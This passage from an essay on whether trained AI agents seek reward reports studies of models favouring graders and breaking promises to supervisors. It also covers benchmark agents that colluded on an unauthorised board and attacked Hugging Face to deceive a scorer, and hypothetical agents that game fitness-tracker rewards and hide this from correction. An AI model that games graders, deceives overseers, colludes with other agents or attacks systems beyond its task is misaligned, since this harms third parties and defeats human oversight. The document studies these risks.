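where R is how often the copy uses f. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please.

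They then tested checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints tended to side with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

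| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before seeing the documents. Its behaviour changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected to score well. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b. The gap in favour of the grader averaged 33 points for the original model and 86 points for versions that others had trained to reward hack.

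These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make models aim at a grader's approval. They cannot show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also rarely make a model choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, which is the choice in Turner's definition. In the promise test, for example, a model that breaks its promise still finishes the task, and a program runs equally well with either kind of quotation mark. Some transcripts come closer to offering this choice. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model ignored the user. The researchers chose these transcripts as striking examples, so the transcripts do not show how common such choices are.

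A score-seeking language model does not have the utility function u(h) = r either. It does not receive its score, so it has to predict an answer's score from what it knows about graders. In this respect, it resembles Hibbard's model-based agents, but its utility depends on the grader's verdict. The cleaning robot would end up the same way if its designers accidentally matched "clean floor" to the part of its model that represents the supervisor's opinion.

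Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it. But when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was influencing what the model did.

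### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

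Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve by the permitted method. They had found another way to work out the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for using it. They hoped that Hugging Face held information that would help them deceive the scorer. But OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

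The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
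| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main motive of around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records of other attempts was the main motive of roughly 30 per cent. These figures are uncertain because AI agents did the classification and the investigators did not have time to check it carefully. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack.

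The agents were trying to influence the process that produced their scores. But a benchmark normally measures a model without changing its weights, and the agents would not have felt or observed a reward if they had passed. Like the o3 checkpoints, they acted on a belief about what a grader would approve of, though their belief was false.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help others at its own expense. One with a very large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had already lost its chance of passing, so it may not have given up much. Others arranged to send information to the board after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help them. One researcher told the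 investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but the investigation did not cover how it arose.

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part, but knowing this made little difference to most of them. Wijk and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that the agents wanted to pass, but much weaker evidence about whether they valued passing for its own sake.

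### Rewards from experience

Hibbard complained that the physical world does not send agents a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) reply in effect that the world contains many quantities that could serve as a reward, including profit, exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, and they want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions.

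At present, a human expert often scores an answer before anybody has tried it. Silver and Sutton think this limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent cannot learn from good ideas that the expert fails to recognise. People can still supply what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards, which are based on the consequences of an answer. For example, a person can eat a cake and say it tastes good, rather than approve the recipe after reading it.

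No single measurement would suit every user, so one proposal is to use a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and outputs one number as the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then be adjusted based on how satisfied the user reports being, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

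The proposal is a weaker answer to Hibbard than the list of quantities suggests. The measurements come from the world, but they don't establish that any of the quantities is good. Designers and users still have to decide how to combine them, which is what Hibbard wanted designers to do when they wrote the utility function.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but thinks the plan in “The Era of Experience” would make them callously indifferent to people. An agent that earns reward for the steps on a user's fitness tracker could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. At one point per thousand steps, a user who walks 8,000 steps a day would earn the agent 8 points a day, while a shaker that registers two steps a second would earn it about 173.

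The user would presumably complain, and the developers could correct the reward. Byrnes accepts that training an agent, watching it and fixing the reward works well today. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. The agent that collected rocks avoided its user for the same reason.

Byrnes considers agents that judge plans with a learned value function, which training turns into an approximation of the reward function. He does not assume that such an agent's goal will be reward itself. The two functions can diverge in new situations, as when people like Hibbard refuse an addictive drug that the brain's reward system would favour. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which Byrnes compares to editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but if an agent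 did the same, a programmer would have trouble predicting its eventual goals.

Byrnes and Turner agree that a trained agent may pursue something other than reward, but they differ on how reassuring this is. Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and focus on what training builds inside the agent. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to build concern for people into the agents that Silver and Sutton describe.

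Byrnes is less worried about today's language models because pretraining makes them imitate people directly. Training on human text makes a model more likely to continue a passage as a person did, so it picks up some human kindness along with human language. An agent that learns from its own experience doesn't imitate people this way. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream but doesn't come to want to respect queues. Most people do want to fit in and treat others well. Byrnes attributes this to the brain's innate reward function, but he says nobody knows how that part of it works.

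He is nearly certain that such an agent would only pretend to be kind, but this is hard to test on language models. He also argues that language models are showing more of this ruthless behaviour as more of their abilities come from reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues' results fit that argument, since o3's checkpoints became more responsive to the grader during reinforcement learning, but the results come from a single training run without safety training.
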